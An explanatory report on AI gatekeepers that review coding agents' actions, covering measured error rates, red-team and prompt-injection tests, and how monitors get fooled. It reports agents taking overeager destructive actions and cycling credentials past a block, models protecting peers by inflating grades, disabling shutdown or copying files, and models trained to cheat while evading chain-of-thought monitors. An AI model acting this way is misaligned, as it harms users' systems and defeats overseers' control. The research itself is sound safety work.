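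They had started with a ratio of 50 to 1, but found that the probes missed too many attacks. Changing the ratio to 10 to 1 cut the selected probe design's misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised false blocks on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that is about 600 extra false blocks for each extra attack caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on the attack, and testing can't settle it.

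### What a cascade gains

In a cascade, harmful outputs make up a larger share of what the second stage receives. In the example of 100,000 outputs, suppose a first stage that uses little compute flags 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then receives about 5,090 outputs, of which 1.9% are harmful instead of 0.1%. Even if it wrongly blocks a tenth of the harmless outputs it receives, the whole cascade blocks only 0.5% of all harmless outputs. Claude Code's two-stage gatekeeper relies on the same effect.

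Even a perfect second stage can't catch the five harmful outputs that the first stage passed. A cascade that blocks an output only when both stages flag it misses at least as many harmful outputs as the first stage alone. The first stage's threshold therefore has to be low, which sends more outputs to the more compute-intensive second stage.

Another design lets the first stage block by itself when it is very confident, and sends only the uncertain cases to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues built one from a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini and made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in errors.

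Rafe and Das give a formula for when a cascade helps:

accuracy of cascade = accuracy of first stage + (share passed on × second stage's advantage on those cases)

In their test with 150 kinds of customer request, a small model already trained on the task was right 86.3% of the time. Sending the quarter of cases where it was least confident to Jev, a commercial decision model, raised overall accuracy by 6.4 points to 92.7%, because Jev was about 26 points more accurate than the small model on those cases. Jev alone scored 91.3% and cost more than twice as much as the two models together. The combination got only eight more answers right out of 600 than Jev alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

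The same arrangement can also lose money. Kev-9B, which was not trained on this task, passed 56% of cases to Jev, and the pair cost 8% more than Jev alone and was no more accurate. Rafe and Das counted all errors equally, which would be wrong for a gatekeeper, but their formula also works if errors have different costs. The second stage then has to reduce the cost of errors on the cases it receives by more than it costs to run.

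### Checking the threshold on separate data

A threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data, because it was picked to suit that sample. Rafe and Das therefore chose thresholds on one set of labelled cases and measured the results on another. They let Jev act only when it was confident enough to keep errors among its accepted answers at 5%. On customer requests, it acted on 93% of cases and got 4.9% of those wrong, though the true error rate could have been as high as 6.6%. On business workflows such as handling invoices, it acted on only 17% of cases and got 5.8% of those wrong, exceeding the limit.

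A stricter method accounts for the uncertainty in the sample. It gives 90% confidence that the error rate will stay within 5%, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones. With this method, Jev could act on only 53% of customer requests and 8% of workflow decisions.

New cases don't always resemble the labelled ones. Some customer requests in the benchmark fit none of the 150 kinds, and Jev sent 31% of these to the wrong place when it used the threshold that had worked on ordinary requests. Adding a "none of these" option and choosing the threshold again reduced the share to 19.5%. A gatekeeper faces a similar problem when an agent does something its developers did not think to test.

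Anthropic's thresholds also produced different flag rates in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the older two-classifier design and the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. Fewer refusals are welcome if real traffic contained fewer suspicious requests, but they could also mean that the classifiers were missing more of those requests.

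Measuring a gatekeeper's error rates takes a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false blocks. The miss rate is harder to measure because harmful outputs are rare. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has to sample and label about 100,000 outputs to find 100 harmful ones. Developers mostly use synthetic attacks and paid testers instead, so they measure miss rates only on attacks that somebody has already thought of.

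## How many harmful actions do deployed gatekeepers stop?

In results that Anthropic published in March 2026, its gatekeeper missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. The actions came from real sessions in which Claude Code was working for Anthropic employees. An employee had refused each action at the time, or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic also tested the gatekeeper on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' work and on 1,000 data leaks that the company generated, many of them disguised.

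| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |

The second stage reduces false blocks but also lets through more harmful actions. It released 39 of the 982 data leaks that the first stage had caught, and about one in nine of the overeager actions.

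The gatekeeper missed nine of the 52 actions (17%), but a sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range also depends on the 52 actions being typical of overeager actions in general. They may not be, because the test set leaves out any bad action that an employee approved and nobody flagged afterwards. A gatekeeper might well miss those subtler cases more often.

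### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI published its results for Codex's reviewer a month later. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI staff that users had approved. The other 0.9% look like false blocks, though a few may have been correct if some users approved requests without reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often the reviewer missed harmful actions. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure for injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes other kinds, such as ones that delete or tamper with data, though the researchers say the reviewer mostly let those through because they weren't serious enough to stop. On a harder benchmark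 it caught 96.1% of runs, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the harmful one.

Codex's miss rate of 9.7% on overeager actions, compared with Claude Code's 17%, doesn't show that OpenAI has the better gatekeeper. OpenAI generated its test cases, while Anthropic collected real ones. Anthropic's gatekeeper missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic leaks, so the choice of test set can change a miss rate by more than the gap between the two products. The interval for Claude Code's miss rate also includes 9.7%.

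The false-block rates are also hard to compare, because each depends on which actions the developers count. The seven denials in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions are about 1% of the requests its reviewer saw and 0.07% of everything the agent did. The first figure is more than double Anthropic's 0.4% of tool calls, and the second is about a sixth of it. Codex's miss rates also exclude any harmful action inside the sandbox.

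### Compared with people

In March, Anthropic conceded that the gatekeeper was arguably worse than a person carefully reading every permission request. By August, it had evidence that few people read the requests that carefully.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), and the gatekeeper blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

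The testers also added very little to the gatekeeper. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the gatekeeper missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize as harmful.

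Long sessions lowered the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gatekeeper's rate stayed flat. But fatigue can't be the main reason the testers approved so many dangerous commands, since even fresh testers approved about five in six.

The study shows less than the headline suggests about engineers reviewing commands on systems they built. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, which contained none of their own code, and they could reasonably have assumed that it held nothing worth protecting. An engineer who recognises the name of the production database has a reason to stop and the knowledge to see why. The study doesn't measure how much difference that makes. It also gives no rate of false blocks, and a gatekeeper that refused every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate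 from March suggests that the gatekeeper wasn't doing this, but that figure comes from different data and an earlier version.

Willison (2026) accepted that the gatekeeper is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had only 18 decisions to make, the prompts were in plain language, and they had no other task. Their misses were also milder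 than the testers'. The overreaching action they allowed most often, by 30 of the 34, was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Another group in the same study had help from Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged all seven of these actions and three of the 11 that the task required. The model could only refer flagged actions to the participants for a decision, and they still approved the seven 46% of the time. With a veto, the model would have blocked all seven, but also the three required actions. The set of actions is tiny, but it shows that people can often approve actions that a model has correctly flagged.

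The evidence on professionals working on their own projects is indirect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type was lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If those answers are accurate, many developers are more careful than the testers were. Higher stakes didn't seem to make developers more careful. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types.

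*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked the behaviour of 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agent-written code and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell, and the agents' changes had not become smaller. Reviewing a code change differs from approving a command, but these were real reviewers with a stake in the outcome.

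Even a careful reviewer may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, a prompt contributed to the problem by showing the user a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically.

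Those 80 reports matter for the comparison because many users have already stopped approving actions one by one. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. For users who have turned the prompts off, the gatekeeper's 89% should be compared with 0%.

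### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the gatekeeper in actual use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the gatekeeper.

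This is the only one of these measurements that counts harm in ordinary work, so it would be the most useful if the two groups were alike. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. Users who follow that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which could explain part of the gap.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged sessions with the gatekeeper 2.6 times as often as the others, serious harm would be equally common in both modes overall. That could happen if sessions with the gatekeeper run longer and contain more actions, in which case serious harm would still be rarer per action with the gatekeeper. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so readers can't check this. The result fits the other evidence that typical manual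 approval is weak, but it can't show how much the gatekeeper reduces harm.

Some of the blocked actions were serious. In one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The gatekeeper flagged the commands before they ran. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, but that figure does not separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

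### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's gatekeeper by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the gatekeeper, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, so the improvement on attacks it had not shared matters more. On those, the new version caught half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unshared attacks too, the new one missed nearly 8%.

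This is a real improvement, measured on attacks that Anthropic couldn't tune against. However, the company didn't report the number of attacks or whether the gatekeeper also blocked more harmless actions, as stricter gatekeepers usually do. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot for working out how to test such systems. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

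Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the gatekeeper on. Although this is the most impressive result, it is the least informative about the gatekeeper.

But even with the gatekeeper off, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. The gatekeeper therefore had almost nothing to stop, and one that blocked nothing would have scored nearly as well.

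When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the machine, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time. In Auto-review mode, which adds a sandbox and a reviewer, they succeeded 5.83% of the time. Together, the sandbox and reviewer reduced the success rate by about two-thirds, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of either one. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published these results.

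An attack that fails once will probably fail again, so ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. Counting each scenario once gives zero successes in 72, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well they transferred to newer models. An attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better.

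The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also reports zero successful attacks, in 129 browser scenarios from Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 5, but only with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who could try 15 times succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack that got past auto mode in most of a handful of trials. Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios did not include that attack.

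### Tests that outsiders designed

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests of its gatekeeper. Researchers who did not help build it have measured much worse performance, mainly because they sought out hard cases.

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope, much like "clean up old branches". The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, 81% went through (95% interval 74% to 87%).

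Some of these misses happened because the gatekeeper never saw the action. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review, and agents often fell back on such edits when the usual command was unavailable. But the gatekeeper also did poorly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these requests its verdicts gave essentially no information about which actions the user had authorised.

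The result from Ji and colleagues doesn't contradict the 17% from March, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose and tested the gatekeeper in its first weeks, before Anthropic strengthened it. How much the result matters in practice depends on how often people give vague instructions when the agent could damage something valuable. This does happen, as the branch deletion in Anthropic's own incident log shows.

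*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tasks still ended in harm with a gatekeeper in place. Agents were given up to 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Without a gatekeeper, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 14.8% did, with an interval of 12.2% to 18.0%. These are rates of harm per task, not miss rates, because the agent often avoided the harm on its own.

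In another 102 tasks, the danger lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. One tool deployed a website as requested but also overwrote the site's source code. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without a gatekeeper, a difference that could be due to chance. Each dangerous task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The gatekeeper blocked that command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless ones, as one would expect when the commands look identical.

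Both comparisons with the ungated agent are rough, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the ungated agent ran in different software. The researchers also replaced the models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, following Claude Code's instructions, as the gatekeeper. The results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's rules and the information it supplies than about the gatekeeper that Anthropic's customers use.

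In a cleaner comparison, run entirely inside Claude Code, the researchers replaced the built-in gatekeeper with their own system, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and then shows a judge what changed. With the same agent and judging model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden dangers. The researchers were testing their own system, partly on tasks they had built to expose the weakness it fixes. Still, such a large drop with the same judging model suggests that the built-in gatekeeper missed many harmful actions because of the limited information it was given.

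The evaluation excluded Codex because most of the harms in its tasks would occur inside Codex's default sandbox and never reach the reviewer. A fair comparison of the two products would have to run the same primary model in both and count the harm that neither the sandbox nor the gatekeeper prevents.

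## How does a gatekeeper come to approve what it should block?

Some misses in these tests happened because the gatekeeper never received the action or lacked a fact it needed. In others, it had the facts and still gave the wrong verdict. The remedies differ, since a more capable gatekeeper may read a request better but can't judge a command that never reaches it.

### Taking a vague request for permission

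Anthropic examined the overeager actions its gatekeeper had failed to block and found that in most cases the gatekeeper had identified the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a server's history. It had misjudged whether the user consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project), and the gatekeeper treated this as permission for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the gatekeeper wrongly applied that approval to the new one.

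The same thing could happen with the shared branches. Suppose the user had asked the agent an hour earlier to delete one named branch from the server. The gatekeeper would find a real instruction to delete a branch on the right server and might treat it as permission to delete 14 others.

The gatekeeper's instructions already direct it to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording them further but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't say what the drawbacks were, but a gatekeeper that requires more explicit permission will usually block more of what users wanted. It also doesn't say how many misses it examined. If they were the nine from its test set, "the majority" could mean as few as five.

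Models can read permission well when the evidence for it is plain. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios that each fix one operation, such as a refund, and change only the evidence that someone has authorised it. Each scenario has four versions. The permission is valid in two of them and invalid in the others, for instance because someone has since revoked it. A gatekeeper that always approves refunds, or never does, gets half the versions wrong.

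Two of the eight gatekeepers tested made no mistakes on 160 versions: Qwen3.5-27B, which reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Three others approved between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden requests, and NVIDIA's Nemotron approved 58. Qwen3Guard approved 72, but it checks only for harmful content, and the text of a refund contains none.

Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 access requests from public examples, using conventional policy software to determine the right answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which answered without reasoning, wrongly approved 261. The larger model's one mistake closely resembles Claude Code's. Bob owned a document inside a folder, and the model let him view the whole folder.

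These scenarios set out the policy and the evidence in one place, whereas Claude Code's users speak loosely, and the relevant sentence may be many messages back. A stronger gatekeeper should help with some of this. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both the risk and the user's intent. But if the user never thought about force-pushing, no model can find a decision about it in "clean up the PR", so the agent has to ask.

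Developers can also overestimate how well a gatekeeper judges whether a request is permitted. In one experiment, Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B fill in a form listing the policy's requirements and the evidence for each. The model approved only one or two of the 80 forbidden requests per run, but the software couldn't read between 117 and 124 of the 160 forms, and it blocked every request whose form it couldn't read. Once the software forced the model to use a valid format, it could read every form, and the model approved six forbidden requests in one run, none in another and three in the last.

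### Persuasive explanations

Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from its gatekeeper because they might persuade it to approve something it should block. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, showed that this can happen. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, towards habits such as complying with harmful requests or preferring a gamble to a safe option. Then they gave it written principles that required the opposite. The more they trained it, the less it followed the principles and the more strained its justifications became. In one case, it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change.

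An untrained copy of the same model then checked whether each answer followed the principles, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. As training went on, it became more common for the checker to catch a violation from the answer alone but approve the same answer after reading the reasoning. Howe and Carroll had not rewarded the model for fooling a checker. Training had taught it to favor one answer while its instructions called for another, and it produced reasoning to justify the answer it had learned.

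The reasoning misled a stronger checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most two of 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. But Howe and Carroll point out that developers tend to use small models as monitors because they are fast and cheap. A cascade, which adds a stronger model as a second stage, doesn't necessarily help, because the stronger model never checks an action that the small one has been misled into approving.

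The experiment suggests a test that developers could run on their own gatekeepers. They can collect verdicts on the same actions with and without the explanation, then count the cases where the explanation turned a veto into an approval. If there are many, the gatekeeper works better without the explanation.

Text that the primary model has only read can also sway the gatekeeper's verdict, including text made to look like the user's approval. This may be part of how OpenAI's testers misled Codex's reviewer, which reads relevant tool results. However, Trębacz and colleagues give no success rate, so it is hard to know how serious the problem is. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request for approval that looks harmless.

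### Harm spread over several steps

An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder, compress them, give the archive a dull name and upload it to a site that the project already uses. Each step is routine, but together they leak the records. A Codex reviewer would probably see only the upload, since the earlier steps can all happen inside the sandbox. The reviewer could catch the leak only if it checked where the archive came from.

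According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most gatekeepers in commercial use judge one call at a time. *AgentTrust* adds a detector for seven known dangerous sequences of calls, including stealing data, harvesting passwords and destroying files. The detector can flag a sequence before it is complete, but it recognises only the seven that its developers listed.

A more general approach, described in *AgentDoG2* (2026), is to show the gatekeeper the user's request, all the earlier steps and the proposed action, and have it give a verdict before the action runs. In principle this can catch a sequence of steps that nobody listed. But rereading a long record at every step takes a lot of compute, and *AgentTrust* puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens.

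Judging a complete record is also a different skill from judging the next step. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a model trained for agent safety and found that it was better than the general model it was built from at judging complete records, but worse at judging single steps. The gatekeeper that *StepGuard* proposes still misjudges 15.2% of single steps and 17.0% of complete records.

Chatbots have a similar problem, because a user can scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long and otherwise harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier partly to catch such requests. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on it, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. With so few vulnerabilities, though, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally robust.

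When attackers scatter and disguise their requests, the requests also become harder for the primary model to follow. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods with Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

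The parts can also be spread across separate conversations, so reading one whole conversation doesn't help. *Magnet* (2026) proposes a running tally for each user. Experts list the capabilities that contribute to a dangerous task, and the system marks which of them each conversation demonstrates. It then merges these marks under the user's ID, so a capability stays on the record once it has appeared. The tally depends on what the conversations have shown the user how to do, regardless of the reasons the user gave.

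Because a tally like this only grows, a chemist who asks ordinary questions for a year could fill in much of the same list as someone with a harmful plan. The list therefore needs to contain combinations that honest work rarely requires. The method also assumes that each ID belongs to one person, and it needs long-term records of what people ask.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a gatekeeper misses 10% of harmful actions, and an agent keeps trying after each veto. If every attempt gets an independent verdict, the chance that the gatekeeper blocks all *k* attempts is 0.9 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

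1 − 0.9^k

This comes to 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20, the two limits at which Claude Code's circuit breaker trips. At Codex's limit of ten denials, it is 65%.

The formula applies the 10% equally to every action, but 10% is an average over many different actions. At the other extreme, the gatekeeper might always approve one harmful action in ten and always block the other nine, in which case retrying would gain nothing. The middle column of the table uses the same beta-binomial distribution as the earlier calculation for three reviewers, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same action.

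| Attempts | Independent verdicts | Correlation of 0.5 | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% | 10% |

Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 80 forbidden requests three times, changing only the random seed. With the simplest instructions, it approved three in the first run, none in the second and 14 in the third. Chance therefore affects the verdict, so resending a blocked request can get it approved. The errors were also not independent, because independent errors at the same average rate would produce about six approvals per run and hardly ever 14.

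An agent's second attempt is seldom a copy of the first. The agent may have read the reason for the veto and found a safer command, which is what the designers want. It may also have found a command that only looks safer. In that case, its chances of approval improve with each attempt, and the formula understates the risk.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) recorded an agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, trying to clear a lock on a calendar system. A gate on destructive operations blocked it seven times as it tried one credential after another, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent described all this in its final report, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. It apparently treated the refusal as a login problem. The gate held every time, but a gatekeeper with an independent 10% chance of missing each request would have had a 52% chance of letting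 at least one of the seven through. Such persistence was uncommon, as the gate denied requests in only five of 90 steps.

Besides counting denials, the enforcement point could store each veto and apply it automatically to any identical command, so that an agent couldn't succeed just by repeating a command until the gatekeeper happened to approve it. A reworded command would still need a new review, and giving the gatekeeper a record of its earlier refusals would help with that review.

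### Leniency towards its own work and other models

The gatekeeper is sometimes a copy of the primary model, so it matters whether models judge their own outputs too leniently. Many studies have found that models prefer their own writing, but a model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or because it can't tell which answer is right.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out these explanations. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, so that writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a set. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores. But Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, and nearly every other model also rated its sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for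 the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that mostly used two adjacent scores, the models' preference for their own sets shrank to 0.003 points.

Labels alone brought the effect back. When the instructions called a set "your own selection", the judges scored it about 0.4 points higher than when the instructions attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

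Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about gatekeepers in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model itself had just done, with the rating requested in a follow-up. The models often rated the same action as safer in the second case. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act.

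The bias also made the models worse at telling good work from bad. Given one code change that passed its tests and one that failed, a model in a new conversation rated the passing one higher 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated its own change in a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings, which seems to contradict Chae and colleagues. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The originality of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, so a label can influence that rating more than it can influence the rating of a security flaw.

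Developers can counter the bias with little effort by giving the gatekeeper the action in a separate conversation, as Codex does, and leaving out who proposed it. They also need to test the gatekeeper on actions that the same model has just produced. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappeared when the actions came from another model, so a fixed set of test cases can make a self-checking agent look more reliable than it is.

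Older findings of self-preference should be discounted somewhat. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined examples from earlier studies by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers when the judge can't answer the question itself. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

A gatekeeper might also approve bad output to protect another model. Potter and colleagues (2026) had models grade another AI agent that would be shut down if it scored badly. Some inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's files to another server. Models did so more often when records showed that they had worked well with the agent. *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive* repeated the main experiments on five models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in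 most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired. Across the four models in this test, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, so there is little sign that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. A gatekeeper's usual decision has lower stakes, since a veto stops one command and leaves the agent running. Even so, a gatekeeper that keeps no memory of working with the primary model has less reason to be lenient.

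### Training the primary model to pass

Developers might want to reward a primary model for getting its gatekeeper's approval, since fewer vetoes mean faster work. The model could respond by learning to avoid harmful actions, or by learning which harmful actions the gatekeeper doesn't recognise. Developers may also create this incentive unintentionally by training an agent on tasks with the gatekeeper switched on, because any habit that gets past the gatekeeper helps the agent finish and earn its reward.

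Most of the evidence comes from monitors that read a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training whenever such a monitor found its reasoning suspicious. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says this can improve task performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour. But the signs of cheating can disappear from the reasoning faster than the cheating itself.

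*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that the problem can arise without any such penalty. Models rewarded only for completing mathematics tasks still began to write reasoning that a monitor could not interpret. Rewarding them for satisfying the monitor made this worse in all three test environments. An extra reward for reasoning that reveals more about the final output kept the monitor accurate. With this reward, cheating disappeared or never emerged in two environments and fell substantially in the third.

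Zhou and Tao (2026) showed in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a good monitor score can mean little after training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones, and rewarded it for passing the visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that returned the answer this test expected. Two of their monitors penalised the model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, since a cheating model reaches its answer almost at once.

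They trained the model three times with each of these monitors, changing only the random seed. In all six runs, the typical suspicion score ended at zero. Yet the share of programs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to begin with generic planning text, which pushed the cheat past the part of the output that the monitor checked.

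A third monitor, a probe, passed its test before training but failed during training because the software read it at a different point in the text, where its score was close to zero from the start. The model cheated in 95% to 97% of its answers, about as often as with no monitor.

The experiment used a small model, monitors that were only moderately accurate, and training settings under which cheating was already known to be common. Zhou and Tao note that earlier experiments in the same environment produced honest models when the penalty was larger and training kept the model closer to its original behaviour. A gatekeeper for tool calls should also be harder to satisfy with words alone, because the agent still has to issue the command that deletes the branches, however it rewrites its reasoning. But the agent could learn to do damage through actions that skip review, such as edits inside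 the project.

Hiding an agent's reasoning from the gatekeeper does not fully prevent the agent from learning to obscure it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Tao cite, found that supervising only a model's outputs can also teach it to do this, even on other tasks. Rewarding an agent for passing its gatekeeper could therefore make the separate monitor that reads its reasoning less effective.

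Zhou and Tao propose checking behaviour with a method that isn't used in training, as they did with their hidden tests. For a coding agent, that would mean looking at what happened to the files, servers and branches after a session, rather than relying on the number of vetoes. The veto rate could fall because the agent has become more careful or because it has learned what its gatekeeper lets through.

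## What happens when a gatekeeper blocks too much?

A stricter gatekeeper misses less but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic made that trade deliberately when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model could give more help with biology and with attacking computer systems than anything the company had previously offered the public, but Anthropic wanted to release it quickly. Precise classifiers would have taken longer to build, so Anthropic used broad ones, which sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

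On earlier models, the classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than models built for protein work did. That skill could help someone develop a gene therapy or design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

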